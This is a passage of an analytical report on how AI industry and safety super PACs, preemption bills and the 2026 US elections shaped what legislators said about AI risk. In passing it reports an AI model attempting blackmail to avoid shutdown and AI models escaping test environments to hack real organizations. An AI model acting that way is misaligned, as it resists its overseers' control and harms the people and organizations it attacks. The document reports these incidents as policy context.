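Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Its preemption clause would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, as examples of the laws the clause targets. The bill would not preempt laws protecting minors, generally applicable laws, rules for people and businesses that use AI, or states' rules for their own purchases. It counted a model's deception of its developer as a safety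 incident. It had no clause to end the preemption if a court struck down the federal duties, so companies could in theory have been subject to neither set of rules.

The bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee at the end of November, and Congress had enacted no general override of state AI laws. On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast points out that it is not settled who would decide whether a law is more protective.

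| Proposal | State laws it would spare | Effect on state laws about catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | Child safety, deceptive practices, voice and likeness | No exemption, and no such law yet in force |
| Bill requested by the executive order, December 2025 | Child safety, data center infrastructure, states' own use of AI | No exemption |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Generally applicable laws and rules on AI after release, such as those on companion chatbots | Three-year override, with federal duties instead |
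| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws protecting minors, generally applicable laws, rules for users of AI, state purchasing | Override in three areas, with federal duties instead |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Any law more protective than the bill | Stronger laws stand |

### Why children get an exemption and catastrophic risk does not

The exemptions look much the same before and after the AI super PACs appeared, which suggests they come from coalition politics. A drafter who needs 60 Senate votes exempts the harms that could otherwise lose him votes. Parents' groups exist in every state, musicians and actors have unions and famous members, and state attorneys general of both parties enforce fraud laws. People who worry about engineered pandemics or uncontrollable AI are few and have no comparable base in each district.

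Safety advocates also depend on allies with other priorities. Anton Leicht writes in *The Flood*, an essay on AI safety money, that the alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium included child safety groups, labor unions and populists from both parties. He thinks most of them would never accept a deal that gave up state laws in return for narrow rules on catastrophic risk. A safety advocate who wants to keep the alliance together therefore has a reason to talk about children, as Steinhauser did, even when his own group was formed to address other dangers.

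But a bill can also protect people from a harm by regulating it directly. The 2026 bills override state laws on catastrophic risk because they regulate that risk themselves, and they exempt state child safety laws because they mostly do not regulate child safety. Counting only exemptions would wrongly suggest that the FRONTIER Act neglects bioweapons, which are one of its main subjects.

The Senate compromise, the executive order and the FRONTIER Act do not explicitly exempt state laws on job loss, and the FRONTIER Act creates no federal duty concerning it. A state law on how employers use AI might survive under the general wording on rules for users. In March 2026 the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026), whose members are allied with unions, urged House Democrats to promote guardrails for workers and oppose preemption altogether, calling preemption "a brazen attempt to silence local voices".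 Sponsors may therefore have seen little to gain by offering these members an exemption.

Leading the Future's money probably reinforced this arrangement without creating it. The network says it wants to keep children safe, and exempting chatbot laws burdens the largest developers less than a ban on releasing a dangerous model would, much as cigarette makers in 1998 could agree that teenagers should not smoke. Catastrophic risk became the center of preemption bills after August 2025, when it should have faded from them if the money had frightened Congress away from the subject. The summer's bills would have given the industry a single federal rule in place of several state ones, which it could want even if nobody had softened a warning.

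Republican leaders have needed little persuading to support overriding state AI laws. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told CNBC that state laws are "hurting innovation" and that overriding them will be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said the obstacle was bipartisan disapproval of "preempting with nothing". He noted that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill that set a federal minimum for privacy, which suggests that they objected more to losing protections than to federal law itself.

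### Safety-side ads against Trahan

The clearest attempt to punish a member of Congress over preemption in 2026 came from the safety side. The week the June draft appeared, ARI began running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation", ArcaMax reported. Leicht, who liked the draft, connects ARI to the Public First network and writes that the ads ignored the bill's safety provisions. The ads linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Because they are issue ads, they would not normally appear in FEC filings.

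Trahan had just put her name to a detailed federal bill on catastrophic misuse and loss of control. By the tests that apply to Leading the Future, the ads counted as a threat to a legislator who names those risks, though they targeted her position on state law. Leicht wonders how many co-sponsors the ads scared away but gives no count. House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft on June 4, too soon for the ads to have had much influence on that decision.

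The ads did not change which risks Trahan named, but they may have affected which rule she proposed. Her position on preemption moved toward what the ads had asked for, first with the narrower July bill and then with the November revision. She had other reasons to move, since her own party's commission opposed the draft and the election reduced her need to bargain with Republicans.

Leicht also writes that the spending has led congressional leaders to encourage members not to take a stand on AI. Bores said the same in June, but neither man names a leader or member, and both may be relying on the same rumors.

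### The Democrats whom Leading the Future endorsed

By mid-April 2026, Leading the Future had endorsed five Democrats: Gottheimer, Yvette Clarke of New York, Jimmy Gomez and Sam Liccardo of California, and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. In an April 15 letter, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) and 13 other groups asked all five to disavow the network. The signers accused it of promoting preemption that would strip away safeguards for "children, creators, and consumers". They also mentioned jobs, deepfakes, rising costs and concentrated power, but not bioweapons or loss of control. None of the five appears to have answered publicly.

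Gottheimer is the best case for a before-and-after comparison, although both networks had courted him. In February, Public First Action ran an ad in his district saying he could make sure AI "serves us, not the other way around". The ad asked voters to urge him to oppose any law that would stop states from writing rules against AI scams, according to Quartz. Leading the Future responded by comparing Public First Action to Sam Bankman-Fried. About two months later, Leading the Future had endorsed Gottheimer.

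Before the endorsement, Rep. Gottheimer mostly talked about familiar harms. *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his office's December announcement of his post on the House Democrats' commission, listed children's safety, deepfakes, new jobs, and propaganda and data theft by China. His March statement on the White House plan added "safe and secure AI models and agents".

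Gottheimer became much more specific afterward. On June 2 he said that companies must share dangerous models with the government before release, citing the risk of cyberattacks and "novel bioweapons" (Rep. Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). In August he warned that OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped their training environments and hacked real organizations. He also backed a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI labs called for international tools to manage the pace of automated AI development (Rep. Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

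If the endorsement had kept Gottheimer quiet, the change should have gone the other way. Public First's ad doesn't explain the change well either, because it was about scams. Events explain it better. Gottheimer cited Mythos in June and the escaped models in August, and he was the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the National Security Agency. Trump administration officials, whom neither network was trying to elect, had also changed their tone after Mythos.

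His position on preemption barely changed. In 2025 he wanted "appropriate carveouts" for states. In March 2026 he said that preemption made sense only if a comprehensive federal standard replaced what states had built, which is close to what Carson of Public First has said. On June 4 he and his co-chairs rejected the Obernolte-Trahan draft in the House Commission on AI's *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026). Both networks could see him as an ally because he wanted a national law and strong rules, so their support probably followed his views.

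Goldstein (2026) is more suspicious, reporting in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* that industry super PACs gave members of the commission outsized support, which seemed intended to shape the party's response to AI. The June statement is some evidence against his suspicion, because the co-chairs turned down a draft that included preemption. But Public First had supported one co-chair, Valerie Foushee, in her primary, so the rejection also fits what her backers wanted. Neither fact shows what the commission would have written without the money.

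Subramanyam, by contrast, became one of six original sponsors of the FRONTIER Act three months after the watchdogs' letter, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office. The bill would have given Leading the Future part of what it wanted on state laws while defining catastrophic risk and loss of control in detail. Two Democrats who were not among the five, Trahan and Scott Peters of California, also sponsored it, so a Democrat did not need the endorsement to take that position.

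The network also endorsed Val Hoyle of Oregon, who had called the attempt to put preemption in the defense bill "outrageous" and a "Big Tech backroom deal". Leading the Future had supported that attempt, so it was not endorsing only people who agreed with it and may have wanted goodwill from likely winners. Hoyle first responded that her record spoke for itself and that she favored innovation, "but not at the cost of people's well-being". Her spokesman said she had not sought the endorsement and learned of it only when the group announced it. She then retreated from her criticism of the group, according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future — then backtracked*. Her retreat is the best sign among these members that the money affected what someone said, but her comments were about the group, not the dangers of AI.

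Accepting the endorsement also became riskier during the year. The organizers of QuitGPT, a boycott campaign, got more than 50 grassroots groups to back a pledge to reject Leading the Future (QuitGPT, *Bleeding the Future*). In October, Guardrails Alliance, a safety-aligned super PAC, began targeting candidates of both parties in competitive districts because they had the AI industry's support (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

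## The 2026 congressional elections and the voters' own AI concerns

Guardrails Alliance targeted industry-backed candidates in October 2026, betting that voters would hold AI money against them. The elections gave that bet some support, but they were also a Democratic wave. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*) and flipped more than 40 House seats. AI super PACs spent about $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Outside New York's 12th District, most of the money went to primaries and to seats that the candidate's party was unlikely to lose.

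### The spring primaries

Leading the Future began with open seats. Redistricting and retirements had created several in Texas, where American Mission helped three Republicans win nominations in crowded fields, The Texas Tribune reported. On the same day in March, Laurie Buckhout won the Republican primary in North Carolina's 1st District with $500,000 in support from the network, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). In Illinois, Think Big spent more than $1 million each on Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. Outside groups of all kinds spent over $50 million on the Illinois primaries, and IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard* rated the technology companies' returns as uneven.

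The network then announced $1.5 million for Republican primaries in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, Fox News reported. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries and two had not yet faced voters, according to CNBC.

That record is weak evidence of how many votes the ads moved, because the network often chose front-runners. Tom Sell, a Republican running for an open seat around Lubbock, won 40% of the vote in March, more than double the share of any rival, before American Mission spent anything on him. It then spent about $579,000 in the opening weeks of his runoff. Leading the Future announced its support for Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa after President Trump had endorsed them.

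The money probably mattered more for little-known candidates. In some races, according to ArcaMax, the AI groups outspent the candidates they were helping. Al Olszewski, a Montana Republican, said there was "no way as a grassroots person that I could compete".

Public First also backed candidates who did not share all its views. Its Republican super PAC spent about $234,000 before the March primary to support Alex Mealer in Texas's 9th District. She told The Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules and would help write Trump's AI framework into law. That framework would override state AI laws, which Public First wants to preserve. The network may have cared more about a likely nominee's goodwill than about whether she agreed with it, as Leading the Future apparently did when it endorsed Val Hoyle.

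Candidates who supported regulation could still win primaries. La Shawn Ford, who had backed state bills to regulate both AI and crypto, according to Fortune (2026), won his Chicago-area primary despite Fairshake's attacks. After the June primaries, Axios described candidates pushing for AI safety rules as "far from silenced".

### Why the networks left the contested races

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and 42% of that went to the Bores race. Their spending then dropped sharply. Sledge compared FEC records with independent race ratings and calculated that, by late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Despite its $34 million reserve, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election at that point. It ended up spending about $10 million there, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan.

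The 5% figure implies that the networks had put roughly $3 million to $4 million into contested races, which is hard to reconcile with the spending on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted $4.5 million from pro-AI groups for Graham alone by October 30. The ratings that Sledge used may still have classed South Carolina as safe for Republicans. If so, the network's largest spending of the fall went to a seat that had looked secure until shortly before the election.

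Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". This is plausible, but a fund that cared only about value for money might also have held back. Advertising moves fewer voters in a general election than in a primary, and pro-AI groups had put more money behind Republicans, who were losing that year, than behind Democrats ($18.5 million against $11 million, by Rouhandeh's count).

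Rouhandeh argues that the industry spent on Graham because it was desperate to keep its allies, and that her record on AI had little to do with it. If he is right, the spending was defensive and unlikely to frighten legislators.

### What happened in November

Outside New York, the main results of the spending differed between the primaries and the general election. Some amounts cover only the primary, and others cover the whole cycle.

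| Candidate | Race | AI money in support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober (R) | Texas 10th, primary | $747,000 from Leading the Future | Won |
| Jessica Steinmann (R) | Texas 8th, primary | $511,000 from Leading the Future | Won |
| Melissa Bean (D) | Illinois 8th, primary | Over $1 million from Leading the Future | Won |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Illinois 2nd, primary | Over $1 million from Leading the Future | Lost |
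| Valerie Foushee (D) | North Carolina 4th, primary | Over $1.6 million from Public First | Won |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1st | $500,000 in the primary from Leading the Future | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1st | $590,000 from Leading the Future | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina Senate, general | $4.8 million from Leading the Future | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
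| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida 25th, general | $260,000 from Leading the Future | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida 25th, general | $857,000 from Public First | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska Senate, general | $274,000 from Public First | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

The general election amounts come from Sataua. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, finds only $3.2 million for Graham in FEC records, and $72.3 million in total AI spending instead of $79 million.

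Party predicted the November results better than AI policy did. Gage names 13 candidates whom one network or the other supported in notable general elections. All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. The Florida race is the cleanest comparison, because the networks took opposite sides. Public First's candidate lost despite having more than three times as much AI money behind him as Leading the Future's candidate. Voters there re-elected a Democrat in a Democratic year, so the result was not a vote for lighter regulation.

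The wave also turned safe seats into contested ones. Fox News had described Flint's Montana district as reliably Republican in the spring, when the pro-AI spending network entered the primary assuming the nominee would go to Congress. Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group outside that network, also fared poorly. It spent about $2 million in total on Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, all of whom lost.

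Groups that attacked the industry's allies have the best record. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, a super PAC founded by Democratic strategists, opposed 11 candidates, counting Jon Husted of Ohio twice, and all of them lost. Gage, who compiled the tally, warns that most were Republicans running in a Democratic wave year. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom Leading the Future had endorsed in the spring. The wave cannot explain his defeat, so his race is better evidence than the others that the industry's support could hurt a candidate, although he may have lost for local reasons.

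By late October, groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans, according to Rouhandeh. That is more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. If one highly visible attack can make legislators cautious about proposing AI rules, the defeats of Husted and Flint could make Republicans cautious about praising data centers. Research on whether legislators avoid discussing AI's dangers after 2026 should also examine whether they avoid discussing its benefits.

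### What voters did when the ballot asked about data centers

On November 3, communities voted on 41 local measures about data centers, and the industry lost 40 of them. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 21 of the measures in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Several Ohio communities, including Granville, Urbana and Piqua, banned data centers outright. Others, such as Conneaut and Sunbury, banned those using more than 25 megawatts. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

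The margins were often wide, and several Ohio measures passed with more than 70% of the vote (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Voters' reasons were mostly local and practical. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use and local control. Trapnell adds water, noise from cooling systems and strain on the power grid, but also notes that data centers can bring jobs and tax revenue.

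A record of 40 out of 41 probably overstates the opposition. Many of these measures came from organized residents, some of whom were fighting a particular project, and towns that welcomed a data center had little reason to hold a vote. But in an October survey by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building new data centers.

The measures also gave legislators clearer evidence of voters' views. In the crypto fight, a senator judging whether voters cared had to rely on polls and on Fairshake's account of its own victories, whereas on data centers, a member of Congress from Ohio can look up how the towns in her district voted.

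### What the polls measured

Opinion polls show that many people are uneasy about AI, but are much less clear about which dangers worry them. According to Rouhandeh's summary of a September 2026 CNN poll, more than 75% of respondents had fears and concerns about the growth of AI. They might have been thinking of layoffs, their children's chatbots or a machine that nobody can switch off. Leading the Future's own poll found that more Americans expected good from AI than harm. This does not necessarily contradict the CNN poll, because a person can expect benefits overall and still be afraid. Gallup's question about keeping safety rules even if they slow development is closer to the policy dispute, but "safety" covers nearly every harm that legislators name.

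The best evidence on salience is an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Campaigns had barely mentioned the subject two years earlier. But the question combined AI with data centers, and voters could name as many factors as they liked. More of them cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. They call AI's effect on the results unclear, even though their newsletter comes from the Center for AI Safety, which has reason to want AI to have decided the election. Axios had reached a similar view in July, after the main primaries.

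Data centers may have gained traction as an election issue because, unlike catastrophic misuse or loss of control, they were connected to household budgets as well as to AI. A voter worried mainly about the cost of living could oppose a data center because of her electricity bill, without holding any opinion about AI. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, linked the projects to affordability in this way.

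### The harms candidates campaigned on

Winning Democrats talked about data centers at almost every level of government. James Talarico, elected to the Senate from Texas, called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, an exemption that one research group projects will cost about $3.3 billion. The new governors of Georgia and Maine, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, had called for a pause in data center construction. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centers a central part of his campaign and called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Annie Andrews called her opponent in South Carolina "Data Center Darline". *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Semafor on an analysis that found Democrats had aired ads against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races.

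Most of the candidates in these examples won, but so did most competitive Democrats that year. The examples show what candidates thought would help them, which is more useful here than whether it did.

Deterrence explains this record poorly. Leading the Future's funders need data centers, and one of its super PACs existed to support candidates who favored data centers, yet candidates criticized them freely. The spending model above offers a possible explanation. If a fund can attack five critics and 130 speak up, each has a less than 4% chance of being attacked. With the model's invented numbers, a critic's expected loss would be 0.12 points of support and the gain 0.2, so speaking would help the candidate. In practice, the network's super PACs spent almost nothing on attacking anyone except Bores.

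Brown treated two industries differently in the same race. He softened his criticism of crypto, which few Ohioans based their votes on, and attacked data centers, which many Ohio towns were voting on that day. The attacks of 2024 may have made him cautious, but caution about outside money in general would have kept him quiet on both subjects. Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, was advertising heavily in Ohio at the time, according to Ruddock.

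### Did voters or super PACs draw attention away from catastrophic risk?

Voters probably did more than the super PACs to make data centers central to the debate, because their interest came first. Concern about data centers' effect on electricity bills helped Democrats win two seats on Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, in special elections in 2025. Think Big did not run its first ad against Bores until that December. In 2026 Democrats won a third seat and control of the commission for the first time since 1996.

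The money may still have made the issue more prominent. Andrews could more easily link her opponent to data centers because a pro-data-center super PAC was paying for ads in the race. But her line would have had little effect if South Carolinians hadn't already cared about data centers.

It is harder to say that anything displaced catastrophic risk, since few candidates had been campaigning on it. Both networks could have paid for ads about it, but Leading the Future had no reason to, and Public First, whose side spent more, mostly ran ads on other subjects. Federal candidates also had less to offer. A governor can pause construction, a utility regulator can refuse a rate increase and a town can change its charter, but reducing the risk of an engineered pandemic calls for federal or international rules that a candidate would struggle to explain in a 30-second ad.

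Winsor (2026), in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, offers a different explanation, at least for Democrats. Writing in September, he found party leaders strangely reluctant to build a platform on public anxiety about AI, social media and the power of technology companies, with data centers a partial exception. Fear of donors could produce that pattern, since a moratorium on a local building project threatens OpenAI or Meta less than a federal licensing regime would. Fear of donors would also fit the unconfirmed reports from Bores and Leicht that leaders had told members to avoid the subject. But data centers were also the one AI harm that voters could see from the road, so we can't tell from the pattern whether donors or visibility explains it.

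A few politicians who had worked on catastrophic risk did well. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two main bills on it, won his race for Congress with support from Public First, and Micah Lasher won in Manhattan after co-sponsoring the RAISE Act. Both ran in heavily Democratic districts, and Lasher's victory speech was about children, jobs and the environment. Their wins show that a record on catastrophic risk was no obstacle in those districts, but they are weak evidence that it won votes.

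### Whether losing weakened the threat

Leading the Future presented the results as one round of a longer contest, saying it would stay for several election cycles and that 2028 "will show who actually cares", according to Gage. Brad Carson of Public First said, "We showed our might." Guardrails Alliance said it aimed to make AI money "politically toxic". All three groups need donors for the next cycle, and none had an incentive to be modest. Although Carson claimed a show of strength, Republicans his network supported lost in Florida, Alabama and two Texas districts.

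In October, before the elections, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reports. Altman had his own reason to say so, because OpenAI had spent much of the year insisting that Greg Brockman's super PAC did not represent it. He also did not specify what the money was supposed to achieve. A fund can make legislators careful even if it fails to win seats or make the public like AI.

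The argument that losing destroys a threat follows from Bachrach and Baratz's conditions. After November, a member in a competitive district has reason to doubt both that the network would attack her and that an attack would do her much harm, because the network had mostly stayed out of contested races and then lost the general election race where it spent the most. White makes the same argument about crypto.

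Most members of Congress never face a contested general election and fear a primary instead. The network's candidates had won 25 of the 26 primaries decided by the summer, though many may already have been ahead. The only candidate it seriously tried to defeat lost. The network has just over $20 million left, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores or about 40 the size of the one for Jessica Steinmann. A first-term representative with a weak challenger would have to take half a million dollars of advertising seriously.

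The reply makes a better case that the network can hurt candidates than that it is willing to. Funders benefit from backing winners in primaries, and Leading the Future has mostly done that. It has not announced another target since Bores. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts did not sound worried. After the data center votes, he said that technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). But Markey has represented Massachusetts in Congress since the 1970s, and newer members may take longer to conclude that they need not worry.

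## What hearings, letters and bills show legislators naming

After Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with the AI industry's money, members of Congress continued to speak about AI risks. In 2026 members of both parties warned that people might lose control of AI, and several wrote bills to prevent it. But that year an Anthropic model also showed alarming hacking skills and OpenAI's agents carried out a real break-in, and such events tend to prompt warnings. Warnings could therefore have become more common and still have been fewer than they would have been without the threat of attack ads.

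### Six Senate hearings and 18 state reports

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on the oversight of AI in 2023 and 2024, before Leading the Future existed. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines all 15 hours of testimony to find the beliefs that witnesses and senators shared. Leach describes the 21 witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her figures conflict. She counts ten of sixteen participants as industry in the text, while her list of all 21 labels eight as technology industry and another five as partly or formerly in it.

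Senators adopted three beliefs that industry witnesses put forward: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must build it to protect American values. Senators often dropped the witnesses' qualifications. Sam Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer, but at the second, subcommittee chairman Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

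Blumenthal also talked about danger, and thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. But he said the pause in development that many experts had requested was not going to happen. On Leach's reading, he ruled out a remedy because he believed AI was unstoppable, without anyone having to threaten him. That would be an example of message-setting two years before the first AI attack ad. Her evidence is one critic's interpretation of selected statements, so it can't show how many senators held these beliefs or whether they learned them from the witnesses.

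State officials left out many more risks. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of those committees had published reports. They recorded every risk each report mentioned, however briefly, and compared the results with 65 research documents in the AI Risk Repository, a catalog of AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Of the 15 state reports with a clear date, 13 came out between 2020 and 2024 and two in 2025.

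| Risk | Share of state reports | Share of research documents |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 0% | 48% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Environmental harm | 16% | 38% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 44% | 40% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 41% |
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% |

The 16% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm is three of the 18 reports. The paper's text gives 13% for the same risk, but no whole number of reports out of 18 equals 13%.

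Fear of AI super PACs cannot explain why the committees ignored loss of control, because nearly all the committees had finished their work before those groups existed. The committees' assignments explain part of the omission. Ten of the 18 reports discussed how state agencies could use AI themselves, a subject that leads more naturally to biased software than to engineered viruses. Committees also heard a lot from companies. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and three from civic groups. The comparison with the repository also exaggerates the gap, because the repository contains only documents that set out to classify AI risks.

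### The June 2025 hearing on China

Some members of Congress were talking about loss of control two months before Leading the Future launched. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a transcript from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, records a June 25 hearing that was officially about beating China. Sixteen members attended and 14 spoke.

Four of them, two from each party, raised the possibility of AI escaping human control. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe". He was drafting a bill to require that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, be aligned with human values. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a government could lose control of an advanced system and leave the whole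 world to deal with it. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, was disturbed by an experiment in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, worried about AI that does its own research and solves problems in ways people can't control.

Other members asked about cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, deepfakes and jobs. No member mentioned biological weapons, although two of the three witnesses did.

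The witnesses supplied much of this list. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the blackmail experiment in his opening statement, and Dunn had already read about it in Clark's newsletter. Tokuda began her question by citing the testimony of Mark Beall, who runs government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Members may have been worried before they met either man, but the safety side was giving them examples and vocabulary well before it had its own super PACs.

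Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, written that week, praised a level of awareness that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". It also recalled a similar burst of interest in spring 2023 and admitted that its optimism might be wishful thinking.

The transcript also shows that some arguments people might credit to Leading the Future predate it. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, complained of "a patchwork of States regulating AI" two months before the network launched. Ritchie Torres told the hearing that AI dominance should be the country's highest strategic priority and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The network endorsed him later, as one would expect if it selects candidates who already share its views.

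### Counting members who take advanced AI seriously

One researcher tried to survey all of Congress for a few hundred dollars by having Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in September 2025, search the web for every member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the statements for how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about human extinction, and how far competition with China dominated their views. About 20 members took AGI seriously. For 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, Claude found no substantial quotes about AI.

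Taking AGI seriously did not depend on party, but the members most worried about extinction were mostly Democrats. About a third of the members on the list worried less about advanced AI itself than about China building it first. One of them was Pete Ricketts, the Nebraska Republican whom Public First supported in his 2026 Senate race.

The scores are noisy, as the researcher warned. He checked many quotes and found few errors, but a language model may score the same statement differently on another day. A larger problem is that the survey did not sort statements by date. Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, made the list partly because of a podcast he recorded in 2023. The 151 members without quotes may have said nothing, or may have spoken at events that a web search doesn't reach. The survey therefore can't show whether anyone stopped talking in August 2025.

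A second count, kept by the AI Policy Network, does track change over time. By mid-2026, 40 sitting members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, compared with a handful in early 2023. *The current bottleneck is political will* cites this count in an essay by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that campaigns on catastrophic AI risks.

The essay gives a doubling time of about five and a half months. That can't hold for the whole period, because doubling at that pace for more than three years would have multiplied the initial handful by over 100. If the rate is correct, it must describe a shorter stretch of rapid growth. The tracker's owner and the essayist also both want more legislators to talk about these risks. Even so, the count rose during the months when Leading the Future was most threatening.

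### What members said after the threat

The first important bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, came about a month after Leading the Future's launch. Introduced by Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, it would require companies to test their most advanced systems for loss of control and for scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims, and would penalize companies that did not comply. Neither senator was on the ballot in 2026. Hawley had won a six-year term in 2024 and Blumenthal's ran until early 2029, so they had less to fear from the new network than a House member did.

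House members also raised concerns at a roundtable that a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held with executives and academics on April 16, 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story reposted by the office of Rep. Dave Min, a California Democrat, describes a discussion that soon turned to existential concerns. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would set sensible limits before it was too late. Others brought up pornographic deepfakes, chatbots handling sensitive government data, and AI's energy use. The subcommittee's chairman, Eric Burlison of Missouri, mostly praised the industry and asked how districts could attract AI companies.

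Crane, Frost and Min all named AI risks before their primaries, though having a primary ahead does not necessarily mean they felt threatened. In June Leading the Future announced $600,000 for a candidate in another Republican primary in Crane's state, Politico reported.

The warnings became more specific in August, when 19 House Democrats wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson to demand open hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and attacked another company, and how Anthropic had failed for months to notice three similar incidents. They thought these incidents might be early signs of "a much larger catastrophe".

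One of the signers was Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, whom Public First had supported in her primary. The letter criticized Anthropic, Public First's largest known donor. By the time they signed, Foushee and most of the other signers whose states had already voted had won their primaries, so the letter can't show what they would have signed in February.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont went further than the letter. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence, which he defined as an artificial mind smarter than any human and able to operate outside human control. He also wanted to pause advanced AI development immediately. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who had led the August letter, co-sponsored the bill. Sanders, like Hawley, won a new term in 2024.

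By December 2026 members had put forward three other major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Together with the two earlier bills, they show how far some legislators were willing to go:

| Proposal | Main backers | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | Require tests for loss of control and scheming before release |
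| Superintelligence ban | Sanders and Casar | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Trahan | Let the government block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Require approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | A group with one Republican | Put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm from their models' unintended actions |

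When New York's legislators rewrote the RAISE Act, they gave up the power to keep a dangerous model off the market. Within a year, members of Congress proposed bills to give the federal government that power. If Leading the Future wanted to deter politicians from writing strict rules, it did not deter the sponsors of these bills.

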